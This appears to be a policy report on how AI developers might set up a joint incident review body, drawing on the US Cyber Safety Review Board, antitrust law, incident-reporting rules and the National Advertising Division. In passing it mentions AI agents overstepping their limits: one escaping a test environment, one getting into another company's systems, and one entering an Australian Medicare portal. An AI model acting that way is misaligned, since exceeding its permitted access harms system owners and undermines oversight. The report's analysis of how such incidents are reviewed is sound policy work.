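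The board closely resembles an incident review board for AI developers, because experts from government and industry sat on it together and it did not decide who was liable. But the government ran the board, which dealt with cybersecurity, and much of the evidence about it comes from people who worked for it or campaigned to change it.

### How the board worked

President Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021, after Russian intelligence broke into US agencies through SolarWinds software. It started work in February 2022. According to ProPublica, it had 15 unpaid volunteers, eight from government agencies and seven from the private sector. The Department of Homeland Security housed the board, and Robert Silvers, an undersecretary there, chaired it. The president had no authority to give it subpoena power (the power to order people to testify or hand over documents) or funding from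 Congress.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes, but it had far fewer resources. Wheeler's *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents* compares its roughly five full-time staff and $2.8 million budget with the NTSB's 400 employees and $153 million. ProPublica later reported that the board had no full-time staff.

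Companies could refuse to take part in a review and ignore its recommendations, but they could not prevent the review, because the government chose which incidents to review. A joint body of AI developers would lack that advantage unless its members agreed to reviews in advance.

### What Microsoft did

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge login tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board took evidence from 20 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Oracle, and found that other cloud providers had security controls Microsoft lacked.

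Microsoft cooperated fully, according to the board, and said it would implement all of the recommendations. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. On paper, this was a substantial commitment, because the board had suggested that Microsoft consider giving new cloud features lower priority than security work until security had substantially improved, which is close to asking an AI developer to delay a release.

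Greene, who led the drafting of the order that created the board and later served on the board, gives it much of the credit. But Microsoft faced several pressures. The hackers had read the email of senior officials, the US government was a major customer, and a House committee questioned Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, after the report came out. The board had also asked the government to tighten its security checks on the cloud services it buys. One case can't show how much the critical report mattered compared with pressure from such a powerful customer.

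The Cyber Safety Review Board's earlier work on Lapsus$, a hacking group, is a clearer example of a regulator acting as a backstop. The board recommended that the Federal Communications Commission act against SIM swapping, in which a criminal moves a victim's phone number to another phone. The board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024) records that the commission adopted rules on this in November 2023 and that its chairwoman cited the recommendation. Phone companies had to follow the commission's rules, though they had been free to ignore the board.

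How much Microsoft changed is harder to establish. The board lost its members ten months after the date of the report, so they had little time to check. Greene now suggests that the board's staff track recommendations between reviews, as the NTSB's staff do.

A smaller episode better shows what the board could achieve by asking. On 6 September 2023, Microsoft said in a blog post that it had probably found out how the hackers got the key. In November it admitted to the board that the post was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the post until 12 March 2024. By then the board had repeatedly asked about a correction and was about to finish its report, which is dated 20 March.

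Microsoft took about four months to correct a blog post, though the correction itself took little work. A body with the power to order a correction could have obtained it in November. The timing suggests that the approaching report influenced Microsoft more than the board's questions did. An AI review board that can't punish anyone should therefore at least control when it publishes, and it could give the company a deadline by setting the publication date early.

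### How long the reviews took

The board completed three reviews in just under three years.

| Subject | Result | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds hack | No review | The president's order of May 2021 set a 90-day deadline |
| Flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software | Report in July 2022 | About 5 months after the board started work |
| Lapsus$ and related hacking groups | Report in August 2023 | 13 months after the first report |
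| Microsoft email hack | Report dated 20 March 2024 | 222 days after the government announced the review |
| Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hack of US telecoms companies | Unfinished | The government dismissed the members in January 2025 |

The Microsoft review took about eight times as long as the 28-day outside review of the Hugging Face attack, but it covered far more because the board examined security across the cloud industry. Microsoft's submissions didn't begin until November 2023, about three months after the government announced the review. Subpoena power might have made them start sooner, but the board doesn't blame Microsoft for the delay.

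Microsoft promised changes despite the delay. The review board relied on publicity and on the government's power as a customer and regulator, whereas the body in the model of late punishment could only exclude members. A company may fear a damning report even seven months later, particularly if it still sells the product.

Delay can do more harm to other companies, which need the lessons before they are attacked. In September 2023, a month after the Lapsus$ report, hackers used similar techniques against the casino companies Caesars and MGM. The board cites these attacks as evidence that its findings were timely. The casinos had only about a month to act on the advice, though an earlier report would have helped only if they had followed it.

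The board's slow pace also made it vulnerable to a change of government. A review as long as the Microsoft one would have had to begin by mid-June 2024 to finish before the administration changed on 20 January 2025. Companies were still responding to the Salt Typhoon hack in late 2024, so the board had little chance of finishing its review of the hack in time. A voluntary body for AI developers wouldn't depend on an election, but a member could leave or a funder could withdraw during a long case. The body could reduce the damage by publishing interim findings.

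Some delay is useful. Greene argues that the board should not start a review during an attack, because the people trying to stop it would have to answer questions at the same time. Wheeler goes further and recommends investigating old cases, such as the 2017 theft of data from the credit bureau Equifax. After several years, most confidentiality agreements have expired, the lawsuits are over and witnesses may be more willing to talk.

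Waiting years to investigate would work badly for AI incidents, because a developer may cut off access to the model involved, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. A joint board could immediately ask companies to preserve logs and model versions, then interview staff once the incident is under control.

### The review that never happened

The board was supposed to review the SolarWinds hack first. Homeland Security officials instead assigned it the Log4j flaw, which they considered more urgent, and it never reviewed SolarWinds. Silvers told ProPublica that government and industry had already studied the hack closely. The department also called the 90-day deadline "unachievable".

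This decision may have done harm. The SolarWinds hackers had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product, and a whistleblower told ProPublica that the company had known about the flaw and refused to fix it. No government review publicly examined this. Cybersecurity experts and elected officials argue that a proper investigation could have exposed Microsoft's weak security culture and led to changes that prevented or limited the 2023 attack. Homeland Security replies that the two incidents were quite different and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have found the same problems.

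The board would probably have had time to review SolarWinds before the second attack. If it had started in February 2022 and taken 222 days, it would have finished that September, eight months before the hackers got into Microsoft's email systems. But the board couldn't force anyone to testify, so it might have missed the whistleblower's story. Microsoft also might not have acted fast enough. The critics plausibly argue that the review was worth doing, but they don't have strong evidence that it would have prevented the second attack.

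Slowness and weak powers do not fully explain why the board did not review SolarWinds. The board could have taken longer than 90 days, as it did with Microsoft, and it completed that review without a subpoena. Senator Ron Wyden suspects that officials avoided SolarWinds because a review would have exposed the government's own negligence. Silvers's explanation is more innocent, but under either explanation, the officials in charge were free to skip an incident that the president had told the board to examine.

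Nobody corrected this afterwards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, first found that the board had not carried out the president's instruction. Homeland Security objected, and the auditors accepted two other documents in place of the missing review. One was the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes. The other was a secret study by the National Security Council that the auditors had not seen.

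A body run by AI developers would have similar reasons to avoid an embarrassing case. Its charter could specify which incidents it must review, such as any in which one member's agent gets into another company's systems. Greene also wants clearer criteria, but his would leave the board more discretion. It would review only serious incidents that nobody else is examining properly, and only when it expects the review to improve security. Those are reasonable ways to save effort, but officials could have justified skipping SolarWinds by saying that others were already examining it properly.

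### Competitors on the board

Board members had to step aside when a review examined their employer's products or those of a competitor. Three of the seven private-sector members did so in the Microsoft case, including the vice chair, Google executive Heather Adkins. That left twelve participants, eight of them federal officials. Private-sector members served in a personal capacity and could not tell their employers what they learned, Silvers told Lawfare.

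These precautions did not satisfy Microsoft. Smith told Congress that it was a mistake to let a company's competitors sit on the board reviewing it, and warned that other companies might not be as cooperative as Microsoft. Wheeler had already raised a similar concern, that companies might see the board as a way for its members to force their competitors to open up. Smith had an obvious motive, since the board had just criticised Microsoft, but the concern is fair because a member who steps aside from one case still serves with the people deciding it.

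The same rule would be much harder to apply in AI. If the FMF set up a review board of its members' employees and the board reviewed OpenAI, everyone on it would have to step aside, because the other five companies are all competitors. Developers would need to appoint most of the board from elsewhere, such as universities, security firms or retired staff with no remaining shares. Greene proposes letting the Cyber Safety Review Board add temporary voting members with the right expertise, which could also work for an AI body.

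### Why companies feared a board without powers

The Salt Typhoon review showed that a body can worry companies even when it can't compel or punish them. The review board made its recommendations through the head of CISA, the government's cyber defence agency, and companies widely saw it as part of CISA. CISA was also helping companies respond to the hack, and some of them, including victims, worried that it would tell the board what they had said in an emergency.

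Greene, then a senior official at CISA, spent much of his time from late autumn until 20 January assuring companies that this would not happen. He was astonished that they were more comfortable sharing sensitive information with agencies that investigate crimes or collect intelligence than with CISA. Their caution could have slowed the response to the hack, so the review may have done harm before it had produced anything.

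The fear was about where information might go, and a lack of enforcement power did not ease it. Greene proposes moving the board's staff out of CISA and stating in the board's charter that it has no special access to what agencies learn while responding to an attack. An AI body that both relays urgent warnings and reviews incidents would need to separate those two functions in a similar way. Otherwise, a developer might withhold a warning for fear that reviewers would later use it.

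Greene also wants the board to have a limited power to compel cooperation, perhaps with approval from officials outside it. He argues that the board would rarely need to use this power, because companies that knew about it would be less likely to resist. His argument is plausible, but the Microsoft case doesn't show that the board needs this power, and companies already nervous about the board might share even less voluntarily. Separating the board from emergency response first would make the power easier to accept.

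### The dismissals and what followed

The Trump administration removed the board's members on 20 January 2025, along with those of every other Homeland Security advisory committee. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes a memo that gives the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources". Since the decision covered all the committees, it is poor evidence that anyone had judged this board too slow or too weak.

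The board was vulnerable because it rested on an executive order. In March 2023, Homeland Security proposed a law that would make it permanent and give it dedicated funding, full-time staff and limited subpoena power, but by mid-2024 no member of Congress had sponsored it. In May 2025, a group of senators wrote to the department urging it to re-establish the board (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). In September 2025, Greene wrote that the administration had kept the founding order but appointed no new members.

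AI incidents have since revived interest in the idea, although lawmakers are proposing new boards. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 for a board with five full members and subpoena power. It would cover near misses and attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure. A House Republican and a House Democrat introduced another bill in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that their board would sit within CISA, the arrangement that Greene came to regret.

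Both bills, neither of which is law, would keep the old board's focus on learning from incidents, since neither proposed board would assign liability. Markey's bill would also let its board demand evidence, which the old board could not do.

### Which companies cooperate, and which join

Microsoft's cooperation may be a poor guide to how other companies would behave. It was the only company whose conduct was the main subject of a completed review. The first report was about a flaw in open-source software, and the second was about hackers. A company with more to hide, or without the government as a customer, might refuse to cooperate. If a voluntary board hears only from companies that are willing to talk, its record will make its powers look more effective than they are.

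If a membership scheme is easy to join and nobody checks members' behaviour, companies with poor safety records gain the most from joining, because membership makes them look responsible. Members may then have worse records than outsiders even if the scheme improves those records.

Suppose developers in a joint body averaged ten serious incidents a year before joining and eight afterwards, while those outside averaged four throughout. The members' incidents fell by 20% and the outsiders' did not fall, but the body would look useless in a comparison of only the later figures, because members still had twice as many incidents. Comparing the changes could also mislead, because companies often join after an unusually bad year and many would have improved the next year anyway. A fairer test would compare members with outsiders that had equally bad records at the start.

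The bias could also run the other way in AI. The developers that care most about safety may join first, and the body would then get credit for habits they already had. With only about eight large developers, no statistical method can fully remove either bias. A better approach is to track individual recommendations and check whether and when the company acted, and whether it had already planned to. The dates of Microsoft's correction to its blog post allow that kind of check.

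## What legal and competitive risks do AI developers see in a joint body?

AI developers worry that working together on safety could break antitrust law, give evidence to people suing or investigating them, and reveal secrets to competitors. The antitrust risk depends mostly on what the joint body does. Members can probably exchange warnings and review past incidents under existing US law, but an agreement to delay a release could be illegal even if the reasons for it are good. The evidence is companies' public statements and lawyers' predictions about largely untested questions.

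### Which joint actions risk breaking antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few types "per se", without considering the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output are among these types, and that a joint pause in AI development looks much like an agreement to limit output.

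Safety may not be a good defence against an antitrust claim. Felstead cites a case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, because they fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction.

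Sharing technical warnings carries much less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Sharing AI vulnerabilities, defensive techniques or incident reports is similar, but discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of development is closer to coordinating on output. The table applies this distinction to a joint body, and its ratings are rough because legality depends on the facts of each arrangement.

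| What the joint body does | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on a jailbreak or a flaw in a safeguard | Low | The information is technical and helps members protect their systems |
| Publishes the causes of a past incident | Low | The report need not reveal anyone's plans |
| Recommends a delay that the developer can refuse | Moderate | The developer decides alone, but rivals may learn its release date |
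| Expels a member | Depends on what membership provides | The company may lose something it needs to compete |
| Tells members each other's release dates or training budgets | High | Competitors could use the information to coordinate |
| Holds members to a promise to delay releases | Very high | Competitors have agreed to limit output |

Suppose a developer complains to a panel that a competitor's model, due out in three weeks, can help an amateur make a pathogen. The panel could have independent experts test the model and send the results only to the company that built it. If that company postponed the release on its own judgement, the antitrust risk would be small. The risk would be much larger if the panel told the complainant the release date, or if both companies had promised in advance to obey the panel. Antitrust plaintiffs can claim triple damages, so customers who proved that an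 illegal delay had cost them $50 million could recover $150 million.

Stronger enforcement increases the legal risk. Felstead shows this with a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the risk is low because there is no agreement. Commitments, verification and penalties would make the pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. The scheme is easier to defend if each developer instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, though one company's failed test still restricts another's output.

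Expulsion is the main sanction available to a voluntary body, but a small developer that lost access to warnings about jailbreaks could argue that its larger competitors had made its product less safe in order to win its customers. The body could reduce this risk by publishing its grounds for expulsion, letting outsiders decide the case and still sending urgent warnings to the expelled company. But expulsion is a weaker deterrent when the expelled company keeps more of its members' benefits.

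### The dispute over a waiver

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His plans covered much more than exchanging warnings. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes plans for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards, and possibly to limit the computing power they use for training and their use of AI to improve AI.

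Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson responded three days later. Speaking personally and without naming Anthropic, he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In his view, they wanted barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. An agreement to delay releases would also weaken evidence he had given of healthy competition. In August, he had cited near-weekly releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

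OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that these talks did not require a waiver. *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* (Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg) reports that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow development. This narrower scope explains much of the difference between Lehane and Amodei, although Amodei's reference to "conversations" suggests that he thought even some discussions were legally risky.

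Several current and former officials agreed with Lehane, at least on ordinary safety work. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. On 17 September he said that none had asked to meet, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. This is some reason to doubt that antitrust law had kept companies from setting up a joint body. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026: *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

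Companies have some reason to be uncertain about antitrust rules. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Anthropic has said that clearer rules would help determine how developers can collaborate on safety standards. Even information sharing attracts some attention. Semafor asked the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division at the time about developers' cooperation against model copying. He declined to discuss the case but said that his team monitored such matters in AI (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

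A developer can seek reassurance without a new law by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. According to ProMarket, the company explains a proposed collaboration and the department gives guidance on its legality. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A favourable letter would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, though Mondaq notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive.

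Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data. The exemption would help an incident review board more than a panel that wanted to delay a release. For a board that only investigates and recommends, a business review letter looks like a sensible first step. Members that want to bind one another to a delay would need much stronger protection. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require the delay, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

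### The "cartel" objection

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as accepting that AI needs guardrails but disputing "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez has a commercial interest in this dispute because Cohere is trying to win customers from American competitors. A few months earlier, Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, reported his warning against depending on foreign AI, which also serves that interest.

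The objection doesn't depend on Gomez's motives. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls Amodei's proposal a case of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic would accept permanent outside evaluators voluntarily and then ask governments to impose them on its competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That averages $200 million a year, which is 0.4% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion and 40% for one with $500 million.

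A joint body could hurt small companies in the same way without charging them anything. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model meets it. If the largest developers chose a test that only companies with a huge security team could pass, they could keep a newcomer off the market while sincerely believing they were protecting the public.

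Supporters of cooperation answer these concerns in several ways. Altman says that developers need to coordinate to have enough time to make AI safe. Felstead proposes a narrow mechanism with conditions to stop companies from using it as cover for collusion. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, told the antitrust agencies that the important question is whether competitors are likely to restrict output, fix prices, exclude others or suppress innovation, not whether they coordinate.

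By that test, the cartel objection is strong against an agreed slowdown but fairly weak against an incident review board. A board that explains how an agent escaped from a test environment does not restrict anyone's output, and small companies may benefit most because they have fewer staff to investigate such failures. Small companies would have more reason to object if the board shared its findings only with members, charged everyone the same large fee, or let the biggest companies choose the reviewers.

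### How a joint body's file could reach a court or an investigator

A joint body would gather in one place much of the material that a plaintiff or an investigator would want. In September 2026, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The commission can demand documents without first suing anyone. If a joint board had gathered logs, interview notes and draft findings on the Hugging Face attack, investigators could ask for the whole file instead of working out which documents to request.

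The same file would be useful in California's lawsuit against OpenAI and in Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, have put AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents on their oversight agenda, and that Senator Markey joked about how many subpoenas they would issue.

A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to say as little as possible. Suppose a developer faces a $200 million lawsuit and has a 20% chance of losing. If giving a review board a candid account raised that chance to 30%, the developer's expected loss would rise by $20 million. The patient company in the earlier example would give up at most $18 million to keep its membership, so it would leave rather than give the account. The lawyers would also have to explain any unlucky wording, such as an engineer's email saying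 that "we should have seen this coming".

Legal privilege gives developers only limited protection when they share information with a joint body. In the US, it generally covers confidential communications in which a company seeks legal advice from its lawyers, and separate rules protect much of their preparation for a lawsuit. A company that gives this material to a competitor or a panel may lose the protection. Privilege also does not cover the underlying facts, so a court could still order the company to produce its logs. Mediation often has stronger confidentiality rules, so a panel has another reason to try to mediate a settlement before issuing a finding.

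A limited-use protection could protect developers more, but only if it is backed by law. The FMF's limits on how members use shared information are only a private agreement, which can't stop a court or regulator from demanding it. A statute could prevent a regulator from using a voluntary disclosure against the company that made it, but injured customers might still use the disclosure in private lawsuits unless the statute covered those too.

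Refusing a recommendation would create a particularly damaging document. If a board told a developer to fix a weak safeguard, the developer refused and the safeguard later failed, a plaintiff could show that the company had received a specific warning. This risk puts some pressure on developers to follow findings that are non-binding under the board's charter. It also gives a nervous company another reason not to take part, since it would then never receive such a warning from the board.

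Staying silent also carries risks. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's December 2026 guidance tells companies to be ready to answer prosecutors' questions about their AI. The guidance also cites the White House accord's call for companies to detect and fix problems quickly. A developer that had carried out a board's recommendations would have something useful to show prosecutors.

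### What a competitor could learn from an incident file

The agents' step-by-step records in an incident file may show what an unreleased model can do, how its developer tests it, which tools it uses and which safeguards failed. Internal messages in the file may reveal when the developer planned to launch the model. A competitor could also use a large collection of an agent's reasoning to train its own model, a form of copying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already cooperate to detect.

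Developers can limit such risks when they test each other's products. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Each would use the other's ordinary developer access, and both would guarantee not to keep the other's data. These terms would protect them well, because neither would see the other's unreleased models or internal records.

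An incident review board could not work under those terms. It might need to examine an unreleased model, as in the Hugging Face case, and would have to keep evidence long enough to check its findings and answer objections. It could instead let independent reviewers read the sensitive records on the developer's premises and take away only the extracts they needed. The competing company would receive the conclusions and the evidence about damage to its own systems.

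These precautions would also reduce the antitrust risk, since the most commercially valuable information in the file, such as release dates and training plans, is often what competitors should not exchange. But the precautions would make a dispute panel less fair to the complainant, who could not answer evidence it had not seen. To reduce this unfairness, the panel could let the complainant choose an outside expert to read the restricted records under a duty of confidentiality.

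### How mandatory reporting changes the choice

A developer that must report an incident to a government anyway has less reason to avoid a voluntary body. Reporting rules vary by jurisdiction, and Australia's are still at the planning stage.

| Place | Stage in December 2026 | Deadline for notifying the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Enacted | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
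| California | Enacted | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Australia | Government plan | "Rapidly", with no fixed period yet |

Legal penalties could easily exceed any that a voluntary body can threaten. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would require the largest developers to report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day, so a company that reported 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

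Mandatory reporting would also cover companies that prefer to stay out of a joint body. Amodei argued in September that regulation is the most effective way to pace development because it covers companies unwilling to cooperate voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed principles for legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders goes further, calling for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. Companies can easily opt out of voluntary arrangements. Fladgate reports that Anthropic itself chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release.

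A legal duty to report incidents could give a voluntary body more force. Once a company has told a regulator about an incident, it can no longer keep the incident quiet, so a joint review adds less risk. The regulator could also ask what the body recommended and whether the company did it. A short first report to the regulator would leave the body time to work out the cause. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports will be premature and unreliable if deadlines assume a company has already done this analysis.

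The forum also warns that a reporting law can damage voluntary sharing, because companies will rationally share less if taking part in a sharing scheme triggers a duty to report. For example, a developer might ask the other members whether they had seen an agent behave in a certain way, and a reply might reveal that its own agent had entered somebody's server. In New York, the developer could then have 72 hours to report the incident, so a cautious lawyer would tell the company not to ask.

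The unclear legal definition of "incident" adds to the legal risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Act's definition suits AI systems better than the general-purpose models inside them, and that regulators should interpret it in light of the law's purpose. Until the definition is settled, a company that describes an event to a panel as an "incident" might weaken its later argument that it had no duty to report it.

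The forum's warning and the case for legal duties mostly concern different events. A duty to report is most useful for serious incidents, which companies have the strongest reasons to hide, while the chilling effect matters most for near misses, which they could otherwise discuss freely. A law could secure reporting and preserve open discussion by setting a clear threshold for serious incidents and protecting what companies volunteer below it. It should still require a report when a voluntary discussion uncovers a serious incident, so that companies can't use the joint body to hide one.

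Australia will have to decide how far to offer that protection. On 10 November 2026, after OpenAI's agent got into its Medicare statistics portal, the government announced that it would legislate for all frontier AI companies operating in the country. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), they would have six duties:

- maintaining security controls throughout development and deployment
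- identifying and managing serious risks
- allowing independent evaluation of their models
- notifying the government of incidents rapidly
- publishing safety and security frameworks
- responding to new standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The announcement did not mention limited-use protections, although in October a parliamentary committee had recommended expanding them. On the same day, however, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare incident, including one to explore such protections for companies that disclose incidents and vulnerabilities and another to consider criminal law reform for serious misconduct. If the government adopted criminal penalties without the protections, a developer's lawyers would have good reason to advise against telling the regulator or a joint body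 anything the law did not require.

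## Which voluntary bodies do rival companies use, and what keeps them working?

American companies regularly challenge their rivals' advertising before one voluntary body, let rivals' staff inspect their nuclear plants through another, and pool confidential flight data through a third. All three bodies have lasted more than 25 years, and each is backed by a government agency that can act when a company won't. None of this evidence involves AI safety disputes, and much of it comes from the bodies or their members, who have an interest in calling them successful.

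### The National Advertising Division

The National Advertising Division (NAD) is the busiest of the three and the most like a dispute panel. The US advertising industry founded it in 1971, when people were calling for government regulation, and it now belongs to a non-profit, BBB National Programs. It decides whether national advertisements are truthful. BBB National Programs describes the procedure roughly as follows:

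1. A challenger, usually a competitor, files a complaint online and pays a fee. The fee depends on the revenue of the challenger's parent company, and a challenger in financial hardship can ask for a waiver.
2. The challenger lists the claims it objects to and supplies any evidence that they mislead people, such as tests or surveys.
3. The advertiser defends its claims. It has to show that it had support for them when it made them.
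4. NAD's staff decide which claims the advertiser can keep and which it should change or drop.
5. The advertiser says whether it will comply, and NAD publishes a summary. The advertiser can appeal to a separate review board, and the challenger can ask to.
6. If the advertiser refuses to take part or to comply, NAD refers the case to a regulator, usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and issues a press release.

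The burden of proof in step 3 would also help an AI panel. A developer that complained about a rival's safety claim would have little access to the rival's test results, so it would need a rule requiring the rival to produce them.

NAD has three tracks with different time limits. The fast track takes cases about a single, simple issue and promises a decision within 20 business days of NAD receiving the fee. The standard track allows 20 business days and the complex track 30, but both periods start after the final meeting with the parties, so neither limits the length of the whole case.

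NAD created the fast track because companies complained that ordinary cases took too long for simple issues. Filings nearly tripled in the three years to 2024, according to *NAD 2024 Annual Report*, a summary by Kilpatrick, a law firm that often appears before NAD. In one typical case, AT&T complained that a Verizon commercial implied customers could get a free phone with any plan, when only one plan qualified. BBB National Programs' *Verizon Voluntarily Discontinues “Free Google Pixel 10 Pro” Claim* records that Verizon permanently dropped the commercial before NAD reached a decision.

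This growth is better evidence that delay deters companies than the surveys of corporate lawyers are, because it shows what companies did when they could choose a faster procedure. But most cases still go through the slower tracks, so companies will accept a longer wait when the evidence is complicated.

### NAD's caseload and compliance

NAD closed 143 cases in 2025, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). In 24 of them, NAD checked whether advertisers had kept earlier promises. Competitors brought 83 of the other 119, NAD opened 33 itself, and public-interest challengers brought three.

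| Outcome of the 119 new cases | Cases |
|---|---|
| Advertiser to change or drop the claims | 58 |
| Some claims supported, others to change | 28 |
| Closed for administrative reasons | 19 |
| Referred to the government | 8 |
| All claims supported | 6 |

NAD's annual report gives no compliance rate, but its figures allow a rough estimate. In 86 cases NAD wanted changes and did not refer the advertiser, which suggests that the advertiser agreed to make them. NAD referred the advertiser in another eight cases, so about 91% of the 94 advertisers agreed. The checks on earlier promises went slightly worse, with four referrals out of 24. Those checks probably covered the more doubtful cases, since a rival has little reason to ask for a check on a company that is plainly complying.

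Most of the advertisers behind the 91% rate gave up very little. A company can withdraw a commercial that was due to end soon anyway, or add a line of text to a web page. The rate would almost certainly be much lower if NAD asked companies to delay their products.

The threat of referral to the FTC seems to help keep companies taking part. BBB National Programs says that the FTC gives NAD's referrals priority, and that companies that refuse to take part often come back after a referral. The FTC doesn't have to act on a referral, so the threat is a call from a government lawyer and some bad publicity.

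Companies also use NAD because they expect to need it again. In 2025 rivals brought seven new cases against T-Mobile, one of which ended in a referral, and T-Mobile brought four. If T-Mobile ignored NAD's decisions whenever it lost, its rivals would have less reason to follow them when T-Mobile won. Smaller companies use NAD too. GuruNanda, which sells mouthwash and teeth-whitening strips, brought four cases against Procter & Gamble, although NAD found Procter & Gamble's claims fully supported in three.

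### AI developers before NAD

AI developers have appeared before NAD, but only to answer NAD's own inquiries. In September 2024, Google agreed to remove a video about its Gemini model from search results after NAD asked whether it accurately showed the speed and quality of the model's responses. BBB National Programs' *Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini Capabilities* (2024) adds that the video stayed online beside a blog post explaining how Google had made it. NAD also reviewed Apple's and Microsoft's claims about AI products in 2025. As Mondaq's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny Of AI Advertising Claims* points out, NAD opened all of that year's AI cases itself. Its list of cases for 2025 includes none by or against OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

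Microsoft, a frontier developer, promised to follow non-binding recommendations about its advertising even though it disagreed with parts of the decision (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported*, 2025). It had advertised that up to 75% of users said its Copilot assistant made them more productive. The National Advertising Division (NAD) objected that the underlying study measured how productive people felt, which did not support a claim about how productive they were. Microsoft's promise is encouraging, though rewording an advertisement is a small concession.

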